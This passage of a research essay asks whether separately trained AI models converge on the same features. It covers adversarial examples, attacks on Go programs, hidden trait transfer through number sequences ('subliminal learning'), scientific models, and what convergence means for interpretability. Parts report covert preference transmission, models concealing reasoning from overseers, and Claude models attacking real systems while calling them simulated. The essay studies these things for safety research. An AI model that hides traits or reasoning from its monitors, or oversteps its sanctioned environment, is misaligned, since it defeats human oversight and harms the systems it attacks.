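| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is the most convincing, even though its scores are the lowest. A classifier that had learned only what people can see in those pictures would label every ordinary dog a cat and get everything wrong. With random labels, however, the alterations may leave slight visible hints of the new class, and the researcher Gabriel Goh found that these hints could account for a small part of the accuracy.

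The new classifiers did not need the same design as the one used to alter the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures using a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on them. The architectures that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's alterations, as we would expect if they tend to learn the same non-robust features. Preetum Nakkiran, however, constructed alterations that fooled one classifier but not others, and new classifiers could not learn anything useful from them.

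These features are perhaps the best candidates so far for something that many models use and nobody can describe. They seem to contradict the finding by Mahner and colleagues that people can interpret most of the widely shared features of image models, but that study's method may have missed them. It looked for the 50 dimensions that best explained how similar whole photographs were, and patterns too faint to see may contribute little to that similarity.

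Two later studies make non-robust features look less universal and less alien. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that these features were of little use to models with training goals other than labelling pictures, such as filling in the hidden parts of a picture, while robust features transferred well between these kinds of training. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that many networks find when they learn from labelled pictures.

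*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. For instance, an invisible alteration might add a very faint trace of fur. Such a feature can still be non-robust, because the definition depends on how easily a small change can reverse the feature, not on whether people could describe it.

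### A weakness that Go programs share

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

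The opponent had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should hardly ever beat a superhuman program. The rates probably understate the two programs' weakness, because the opponent plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs reply differently.

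People could adapt the strategy better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

All these programs probably used convolutional networks. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a transformer on its own games until it played about as well as the best humans. The transformer lost 2.5 per cent of its games to the original opponent and 78 per cent to a version of that opponent trained further against it. It misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, so neither convolution nor the size of the full board can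 fully explain the error.

Tseng and colleagues then suspected that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the same weakness in a convolutional network that had learned from a million human games. In games that started from positions already containing a ring, the strategy succeeded against this network 70 per cent of the time. It succeeded only 24 per cent of the time against a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, so a network's design seems to affect how serious the weakness is.

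Dangerous rings may have been rare in all these networks' training games, whether people or programs played them. A rule that ignores rings would then almost always give the right answer. KataGo's later training fits this explanation. In December 2022 its developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its training games. The original opponent eventually lost all 50 games in one test against the retrained program, but after more training the opponent won 47 per cent at a stronger setting.

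The Go programs here share a gap in knowledge that people can describe completely, not an alien concept. Tseng and colleagues say the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. The programs may have this gap for different internal reasons. Wang and colleagues traced part of it to a few components in one layer of KataGo, but did that analysis only on KataGo.

Other weaknesses do not transfer even within one training run. Opponents that beat a late version of KataGo did poorly against a much earlier one, and an opponent that beat the early version did poorly against later ones.

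### Pictures that only one network recognises

Non-robust features concern what a network responds to, but in 2023 Feather and colleagues used *model metamers* to study what networks ignore. A metamer is an artificial picture that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph in some layer of a network, so from that layer onwards the network treats the two as the same. If a second network and a person also recognise the metamer, all three ignore roughly the same differences.

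*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could still recognise some of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words. Training networks to resist small alterations reduced the gap between networks and people the most, but did not close it.

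Other networks also had trouble recognising a network's metamers. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), Feather and colleagues found that people were much more likely to recognise a network's metamers if other networks also recognised them. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that both people and other networks detect.

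As a useful extension, the same paper describes making a single picture that is a metamer for several networks at once. With a suitable method, such pictures can look natural and recognisable even when they come from deep layers. This agrees with Mahner and colleagues' findings about shared features.

Whether other networks recognise a network's metamers also depends on how the metamers are made. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different method to find pictures that a network treats alike. For the deep layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised standard metamers, even though the new pictures were further from the original photographs. A network may therefore treat a huge range of pictures as the same dog, including some that look like dogs and some that look like noise, and the standard method happens to find the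 ones that look like noise.

Unrecognisable metamers are also weak evidence of unfamiliar concepts. Networks are rarely trained on noise, so training doesn't correct a network that responds to some noise as it would to a picture of a dog. That response may be specific to one network and serve no purpose.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

The clearest failures to transfer come from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed answers that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favourite animal. A love of owls is easy to understand, but a person reading the numbers would not detect it.

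Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same starting model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a single vector. Instructing the teacher to love owls acts much like adding this vector, v, to its activity. Adding v makes the teacher talk about owls and, as a side effect, makes some numbers slightly more likely, say 412 and 87. A student with the same weights can imitate the teacher's numbers by learning to add v, which makes it talk about owls too. In another model, the vector for owls might favour 53 and 690 instead. That model would have to learn a different vector to produce 412 and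 87, and this vector might have nothing to do with owls.

Blank and colleagues tested part of this account on Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated language models. Adding a model's own vector for a trait made the model better at predicting numbers it had generated with that trait. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar reason why the models need a shared starting point. If training does not naturally produce the structures that link a preference to particular numbers, two models will share those structures only if they started out very similar.

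### What the follow-ups found

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a quirk of one training method. It occurred when they trained a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that full training can also produce the effect, depending on the settings and the amount of data. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time with the smallest adapter and 3 per cent with full training, which needed far more data to transmit the preference.

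The requirement for a shared starting model has turned out to be too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in starting weights, training data or both. They measured how much more likely a student was to name the teacher's favourite animal than a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Each cell below gives the percentage of students that beat every control, followed by their median gain in percentage points.

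| What teacher and student share | Pythia models | OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97%, gain 35.3 | 86%, gain 9.6 |
| Starting weights but not data | 47%, gain 6.0 | 37%, gain 2.1 |
| Data but not starting weights | 16%, gain 1.9 | 48%, gain 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%, gain 0.8 | 37%, gain 2.5 |

"Data" means the order of the same training texts for the Pythia models, and the collection of texts for the OLMo models. Transfer was statistically significant in every row. It also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture (14 per cent of students, with a median gain of 2.5 points). Transfer therefore does not strictly require models to share any one of the factors that Tang and colleagues varied. But the effect is usually much weaker between different models, and the medians include only students that beat every control.

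Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer has been stronger when the teacher writes ordinary text instead of numbers, as in an experiment by Draganov and colleagues. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the teacher's preference, but people and language models could often still identify the preference from the remaining text. Other researchers think the clues in that text explain the transfer. If so, the second model is picking up ordinary meaning that the filter missed rather than a hidden code.

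Tang and colleagues found something similar when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, not just from the text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the list includes probabilities for animal names, even where the text mentions no animal. When they removed the animal names from the training signal in a simplified version of the method, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model to a larger one. Some of the effect remained when teacher and student were the same model.

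They also found that the ability to transmit a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. Some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, and swapping the roles of two models could greatly change the result. This is a problem for transfer tests in general, since a transfer may fail because the student learns poorly rather than because the models' features differ.

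### Shared data or shared weights

Invisible patterns in pictures work in networks of different designs, but a preference hidden in numbers barely passes between two models of the same design. The most likely explanation is that only the first kind of link comes from the training data. A non-robust feature connects a pattern to a label because the two occur together in the training pictures, so any network trained on those pictures can learn the connection. Nothing in ordinary text connects owls to the number 412. That link is a side effect of one model's weights, so another model is unlikely to have it.

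The evidence for the first half of this explanation is strong. Ilyas and colleagues trained new classifiers with their own starting weights and in some cases a different architecture, yet what the classifiers learned worked on ordinary pictures. Regularities in the data are not enough, though. Models with other training goals made little use of the same features, so the task also has to reward the model for learning them.

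The evidence for the second half is more mixed. The metamer results are consistent with it, but networks of different designs also have different starting weights, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two. The table from Tang and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. For Pythia, sharing starting weights helped much more than sharing data order. For OLMo, models that shared only starting weights did no better than models that shared neither, while sharing the data seemed to help a little.

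In both families, models that shared only their starting weights also did far worse than identical models, so starting weights cannot be all that matters. More accurately, a feature transfers if both models have ended up with the same link, either because their data and task lead most models to it or because the two models share most of their history. Otherwise, whether they share the link depends on chance.

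This gives some support to the idea that useful concepts converge, whether or not people have them, because a useful concept depends on some regularity in the task. But it is only a tendency, and the transfer experiments mostly concern faint image patterns and favourite animals, not concepts that let a model outperform experts.

### Shared flaws and shared knowledge

Two models can respond alike because both learned the same thing or because both failed to learn it. The Go weakness is a shared failure. Non-robust features are a form of knowledge, since they help classify new pictures, although they also make classifiers easy to fool. Agreement between language models on wrong answers is harder to assign to either category.

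*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all got the same 160 questions wrong on *MMLU-Pro*, a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged roughly evenly from 23 to 100 per cent across the questions, which implies an average of about 61 per cent.

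*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in much larger groups of models, one with 349 members. When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they had something in common, such as a base model, or if they were more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses a practical consequence, that a model may be a poor check on another if the two think alike.

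Agreement on wrong answers need not come from a shared concept. Models may have read the same mistaken sources, and writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. Some "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions. A model that scores 60 per cent has 400 answers marked wrong, and at most 5 per cent of them can be due to the key. A model that scores 95 per cent has only 50 marked wrong, and up to 40 per cent of them could be due to the key. Accurate models could therefore agree more on their "errors" partly because a larger share of those answers are correct.

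If models shared knowledge that experts lacked, a test like this would count it as a shared error. Researchers could look for such knowledge by collecting questions on which accurate, unrelated models give the same answer but the answer key differs, and having experts work through them again. This would be most informative in subjects where a proof or an experiment can settle which answer is correct.

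## Models in science and mathematics, where human concepts are thin

Science and mathematics offer ways to check answers without relying on expert opinion. They also reduce a problem with the image studies, where models may share features because people chose the labels. Hardly anyone has everyday words for how atoms pack in a crystal or what kinds of light a distant galaxy gives off, so human labels are less likely to be the reason models represent such things alike. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) gives another reason to study astronomy, which is that astronomers have fitted observations from very different instruments into one physical account that researchers can compare models with.

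Human ideas still enter these models. Many models of molecules and materials learn to predict energies calculated with density functional theory, which approximates how electrons behave. Two such models may agree partly because both have learned the same approximation.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some predict a structure's energy from the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. Others read a molecule as a string of characters, such as CCO for ethanol, or a protein as a sequence of amino acids. The list also includes three general language models, each counted three times with different instructions or input formats. Many of the other entries are versions of one design, so the list is less varied than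 its length suggests.

The researchers gave the models structures from five datasets, recorded the last layer before the output, and used four measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| CKNNA, a local relative of CKA | Whether inputs have the same close neighbours in both models |
| Distance correlation | Whether distances across the whole collection agree |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many independent numbers it takes to locate an input in each model |
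| Information imbalance | How well one model's distances predict the other's, in each direction separately |

The last measure can show that one model contains more information than another. If model A encodes a molecule's size and shape and model B only its size, molecules that are close together in A will also be close in B, but molecules that are close in B may be far apart in A.

Agreement between models that take molecules as strings and models that take atomic positions was higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between language and image models. The small molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so a string that records the atoms and bonds carries most of the relevant information, which makes the agreement less surprising. Agreement between protein-sequence and protein-structure models was nearly twice as strong as in the best small-molecule cases.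 However, the list of models includes the protein models ESM3 and ProstT5 twice each, once for sequences and once for structures, so some of that agreement may come from comparing a network with itself.

Intrinsic dimension was also similar across models, at about 5 for the small molecules and 8 to 10 for the materials and larger molecules. On its own, this is weak evidence of convergence, because two models could have the same number of dimensions but represent different properties.

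Edamadaka and colleagues mainly found that models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Chance agreement probably does not explain this. They compared one layer per model instead of searching for the best match. Wide layers can inflate similarity scores in small samples, but they should have inflated these scores little because the study sampled 50,000 structures from each of the main datasets.

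Shared training data is a more serious alternative explanation. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset used to train UMA Medium. Other models trained on OMat24 would probably predict the energies of these materials better and also resemble UMA Medium more. But the trend also appeared among models of different sizes that shared a design and training data, so differences in data cannot explain it there. This is better evidence that representations converge as models improve, although those models have nearly everything except size in common.

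For small molecules, the more accurate models also had representations closer to those of the best model, Orb V3. MACE-OFF was an exception: it was accurate but represented the molecules quite differently. Edamadaka and colleagues think its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, since Orb V3 does much better on a more varied test. Still, MACE-OFF shows that a model can be accurate on a given set of molecules without adopting the common representation.

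### Agreement without information

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the models on large molecules from a dataset called OMol25, which were unlike the materials most of the atom-based models had learned from. The pattern of agreement changed:

| | Materials like the training data | Molecules unlike it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models | Differ from one another | Resemble one another but miss the same information |
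| Most similar models | Those with the same training data | Those with the same architecture |
| Agreement on close neighbours | Higher | Lower |
| Agreement over the whole collection | Lower | Higher |

Nearly all the models predicted badly on the unfamiliar molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same information. For example, two models might encode little about an unfamiliar molecule except its size. Both would then represent the same molecules as similar, but neither could predict much about how a molecule behaves. Researchers who used only a global measure could have concluded that the models converged most where they were least accurate.

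This matters for concepts that people lack, because such concepts would be most valuable for structures nobody has studied. If today's models agree on those structures, it may only be because they have the same gaps.

The table also helps separate three explanations for agreement: shared physics, shared data and shared architecture. All the models deal with the same physics, so physics alone cannot explain why they fall into groups. On familiar materials, two models with different architectures trained on the same data were more alike than two with the same architecture trained on different data. The agreement between string-based and atom-based models is the best evidence for shared physics, because these models differ in data, architecture and training goal. But this agreement might reflect only obvious properties, such as which elements a molecule contains. None of the four measures shows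 which properties two models share.

### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested directly whether models with similar geometry also encode particular quantities in the same way. Using 36 models, they paired images from the Subaru telescope with either images of the same objects from one of three other surveys or the objects' spectra, which record how much light an object emits at each wavelength. When they compared two sets of images, the same network processed both, so most of the study tests whether a network's representation carries over from one telescope to another. This should be easier to achieve than agreement between separately trained networks.

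In all 139 comparisons, objects kept more of the same neighbours than chance would explain, even after a correction for searching through the layers. Larger models did not agree more strongly, though Huh and colleagues would expect them to.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict an object's redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. Within one survey, the probes had an average r² of 0.503. When the researchers applied a probe unchanged to the matching images from the other survey, the r² was negative for all 31 networks, with a median of −1.43. A negative r² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

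A probe can have a negative score even when the network still encodes the information. Suppose three galaxies have redshifts of 1, 2 and 3, and a probe predicts 3, 4 and 5. The order and spacing are right, but r² is −5 because every prediction is 2 too high. Probes trained separately on each survey had positive scores, so the network encoded redshift from both telescopes, but not in a form that one probe could decode for both.

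The match between neighbours did not predict how well a probe would transfer for redshift, colour, brightness, stellar mass or star formation rate. Duraphe and colleagues found that, in all eight comparisons, probes at the layer with the best match between surveys did worse than probes at a layer chosen using physical labels. If overall similarity cannot show whether two representations encode a familiar quantity in the same way, it can hardly do so for a quantity that has no name.

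One of their checks may be more useful for finding unnamed concepts. They removed the part of the representations that brightness, colour and redshift could account for, and most of the agreement between neighbours remained. The networks must have preserved something else about the objects. It could easily be something ordinary, such as a galaxy's shape or the stars around it. But researchers could keep removing known properties until the agreement disappears or they run out of properties. Any remaining agreement would be a good place to look for concepts that astronomers lack.

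### Protein features without labels

Protein researchers have gone further in examining individual features. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold and answers questions about what they do. Its developers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model's internal memory of a folded protein. They checked the features against Swiss-Prot, a database of known proteins, using 562 kinds of label for positions within a protein and 8,714 for whole proteins. Only 13.7 per cent of the active features matched a label, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary.

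About six in seven features therefore had no match, but this is a poor estimate of how many are unfamiliar, because the labels can miss familiar concepts. *InterPLM* (2024) found a group of features in another protein model that matched nothing in Swiss-Prot, but people then recognised that the group detected glycosyltransferases, a well-known class of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. A feature can also be too narrow for any label, such as one in the same study that responded to just two positions in a particular family of proteins.

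*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used a more lenient method and got the opposite result. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote descriptions for every feature in a dictionary of the same size, trained on the protein model ESMC. They assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind, and the rest to a dozen other categories. But a language model will nearly always produce a description when asked for one, so a description alone doesn't show that a feature is legible. The share of legible features must lie between 13.7 and 100 per cent, and finding it would require testing whether each description predicts when its feature is active in new proteins.

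Genome models pose the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compared the features of one small DNA model with known sites on human chromosome 14 where proteins attach to switch genes on or off. With this method, a feature that detected a real but undiscovered kind of site would be indistinguishable from noise.

Each of these results comes from a single model or from closely related ones, so none of them shows that an unlabelled feature recurs in a separately trained model. RumiFold, for instance, takes its input from a model in the ESMC family, so a match between the two would be weak evidence of convergence. Researchers could test this properly by recording which amino acids activate an unlabelled feature and looking for a feature in an unrelated model that responds to the same ones. They would also need a second autoencoder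 on the original model as a baseline.

All the sequence models that Edamadaka and colleagues compared learned from the same collection of protein sequences, UniRef50, so a feature found in two of them could come from the shared data. A match would be harder to explain that way if the second were a model such as ProteinMPNN, which learned from experimentally determined structures. Researchers would then have to switch the feature off in both models to find out whether either one depends on it.

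### What mathematicians make of AI proofs

A system that outdoes the experts in mathematics must still show its reasoning, because a proof must justify every step. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that its system had found using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. The conjecture concerns polynomials that turn a list of bits into a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is how much that number tends to change when the bit flips. Roughly, the conjecture states that if the polynomial's output varies enough and its degree is low enough, at least one bit has a noticeable influence. The proof shows that for such a polynomial of degree d, some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶.

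The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the problem in 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it, and that four researchers at MIT and Stanford have written an exposition. The four had already proved a special case, according to the Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), so they were unusually well prepared. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote, but he thinks people would very likely have found one given some more years.

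An AI can prove a result that experts had failed to prove, even if experts can learn every concept in the written proof. The proof may not contain a superhuman concept at all, since a system could succeed by trying more combinations of known ideas than people have time for.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, is a better candidate. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found that the AI proof uses a completely new code, which in this field means a redundant way of writing data that lets a checker detect errors by reading only a few places. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she called it "some alien craziness".

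The code is probably not alien in the strict sense, because Moshkovitz could already describe it as a recursive construction with a test for noise, and she expected mathematicians to learn a lot from such proofs. But her messages were a first reaction, written when almost nobody had understood any of the 372 proofs. She also found the paper so badly written that people could not read it without AI help, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea is strange or just poorly explained.

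If other mathematicians learn to use the code on new problems, it will have passed much the same test that Schut and colleagues set for chess concepts, but this would not show that other AI systems would invent it. Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists. If it does, the strange code could be a product of chance, like the particular frequencies used by the networks that learned addition.

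Length is a poor guide to how unfamiliar a proof is. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the AI proof of the hypothesis took up 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No person could read that much. But Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that within days Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, so more than 99 per cent of the original was unnecessary.

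Even a proof that everyone understands does not show how the model found it. AlphaZero's moves are written in ordinary chess notation, although the features behind them may be hard to describe. Similarly, a language model might use features that nobody can describe to decide which steps to try, and then write down only ordinary mathematics. To find out, researchers would have to study the model's internal activity while it searches for a proof.

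### Two systems and one theorem

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The conjecture implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. This difference in sign makes the permanent of a large matrix much harder to compute. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that computers have checked both proofs.

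The two proofs seem to have much in common. On a first look, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought that both used a difficult kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, a very old method that constructs something guaranteed to differ from every item on a list. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. They also give different lower bounds on the number of operations needed to compute an n × n permanent. Anthropic's bound grows like exp(log^(4/3) n) and OpenAI's like exp(log^(5/4) n), ignoring constants in the exponent.

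The two systems may have converged on one idea, but the accounts do not establish that the systems worked independently. A few hours is little time to copy a proof and have a computer check it, but ideas could have spread before either release. Both models had probably also learned from many of the same papers, and at least one of the shared ideas, diagonalisation, is familiar to every complexity theorist.

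A month earlier, models from the same two companies had independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve, according to the Russian journalist Самойлова (2026) in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. Even if they did work independently, the models would have agreed only on a result, and two refutations of one hypothesis can use quite different ideas.

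To count such a case as convergence on a concept, researchers would need dated records of both searches, evidence that neither system had access to the other's work, and an expert comparison of the main steps. The idea would also have to be missing from the papers both models had read. The new code in the Unique Games proof would be a good test if a system that had never seen that proof produced the same construction.

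## Does convergence help interpretability only where it matters least?

Even when two systems arrive at the same new idea, someone still has to work out what the idea is. Convergence on representations should make this cheaper, because an explanation found in one model would also hold in others. But the saving may come in the wrong place, for the following reasons:

1. People most need to understand models where the models use concepts that people lack.
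2. The representations of separately trained models agree mainly on concepts that people already have.
3. Agreement makes interpretation easier only for the concepts on which models agree.
4. Concepts that people already have are easy to interpret anyway.
5. So agreement between models helps most where interpretation was already easy.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The closest is *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, which warns that interpretability tools may suddenly fail once a system starts inventing its own physics and mathematics. It adds that a system could hide its reasoning more easily if its overseers lacked the concepts involved. But it discusses the gap between people and machines, not agreement between models.

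*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) also supports the first premise and leaves the second open. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject "automatic convergence", the view that larger models will eventually think in human concepts. They think the gap between human and machine concepts may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen once machines are superhuman.

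### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected legibility to change as models improve. Olah thought the simplest models are easy to read, while somewhat stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. He expected concepts to become crisper as models approach human performance. For example, he had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet. Beyond human performance, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien".

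Olah confirmed in the comments on Hubinger's post that this was "a pretty accurate description". Olah speculated that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, must have abstractions that human players lack. Olah hoped that people could understand them with effort, and expected later abstractions to take "more and more effort". Most of what Olah calls alien would therefore count as superhuman. The difference matters here because convergence can make a concept easier to learn only if people are able to learn it at all.

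Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to become more alike as models improve. If they and Olah are both right, the best models will increasingly share concepts that people find hard to interpret, and the second premise will become less true. That is still a conjecture, and Mahner and colleagues found no sign that more accurate image models share more of their features.

Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post in the same comments, thought image classifiers were weak evidence for the rising part of the curve. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover. People understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists can't read all the details of those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. This counts against the fourth premise, because if familiar concepts are hard to find inside a model, help with finding them is useful.

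Hubinger suspected that the decline at the end of the curve came from assuming an unaided human overseer. With an overseer whose abilities AI systems had amplified, legibility might keep rising or level off. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger also argued that checking models' behaviour will probably get harder as they improve, but that there is no similar fundamental reason why checking their internals must. A more capable model can behave better during a test, but it won't clearly get better at not thinking about the test. However, an overseer can look for the thought "this is a test" because the concept is familiar, and wouldn't know what to look for if the concept had no name.

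Olah has since given more specific reasons for optimism. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They consider the worry that a deceptive model's internal states might look nothing like human concepts of deception, and give three reasons why audits may still work:

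- Dangerous behaviour should come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.
- The model should represent these traits in the Assistant much as it represents them in human characters, so researchers can use ordinary text to find the representations.
- The traits may be active while the model is running, so a monitor could detect them.

As evidence, they cite work by Templeton and colleagues on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features are active on text in which people show those traits, and strengthening them makes the Assistant behave the same way.

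This doesn't contradict Olah's curve, because a system could have a recognisably human motive and still act on it using mathematics that nobody understands. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence may be skewed, because features that a model reuses from its first stage of training may be easier to read than those it learns later. Researchers may therefore mostly be finding the reused ones.

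### Are the dangers unfamiliar?

The first premise has some support from AI safety researchers. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes current work as "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. That view of models' abilities already seems out of date for mathematics.

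But many of the dangers that worry people are defined by human concepts. Suppose a model uses chemistry beyond any expert's to design a drug. An auditor may not need to follow the chemistry to find out whether the model represents the drug as poisonous and is planning to conceal this. *Poisonous* and *conceal* are ordinary concepts, and if separately trained models converge on similar representations of them, a detector developed for one model may make it much easier to build one for the next.

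Superhuman performance also doesn't require entirely unfamiliar concepts. The concepts Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero, for example, seem to have been mostly new combinations of familiar ones.

A defender of the premise can reply that a familiar danger may have an unfamiliar cause. A chess player who knows what checkmate is may still not see which of the opponent's quiet moves leads to it. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't conclude that a plan is safe, because the model may be wrong about the plan or give no weight to its side effects.

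Pierucci and colleagues add that calling behaviour deceptive doesn't show that the model's internal states are organised around deception. The state that determines an action might combine whether there is oversight, which tools are available, how uncertain the model is and how close the task is to completion, in a way that matches no human motive. They compare this state with an imagined feature that is active for a broken promise, a musical phrase that avoids its expected ending, and a late step that changes a computer program's result. "An expectation that turns out wrong" describes all three, but perhaps only roughly.

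Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the problem with an investigation by Anthropic. Several Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. In its written reasoning, one model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite substantial evidence that it was real. Making it clearer to the model that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that an alien concept was involved, but the case shows that a fully readable explanation can leave the cause of an action uncertain.

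The first premise is therefore too strong. Familiar concepts may be enough to detect a hostile intention, but judging whether a plan would work safely can also require unfamiliar ones. Which task is more important depends on whether the main danger is a model that intends harm or one whose plans nobody can check.

### Do models agree only on what people know?

The best evidence for the second premise comes from image models, where the widely shared features were mostly the readable ones. But those models mostly learned human tasks, and the tests used photographs of familiar objects. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that interpretability methods mostly find what people can already describe. They compare the apparent lack of unfamiliar concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected extraterrestrials in such a vast universe.

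Image classifiers of different designs learn some of the same patterns that are too faint for people to see, although these patterns seem useful mainly for labelling pictures. So the premise can't be a general law, at least if "concept" includes any distinction a model uses.

Defenders have two reasonable answers. The first is that the human bias in the evidence will persist in the models. If developers keep training language models on human writing and rewarding them for doing what people ask, that training will continue to favor human concepts in all of these models. The second is that nobody can rely on a benefit that hasn't been demonstrated. Researchers haven't shown that two independent systems share a concept that let both outperform experts, and models of matter agreed most across a whole collection of molecules when they were missing the same information.

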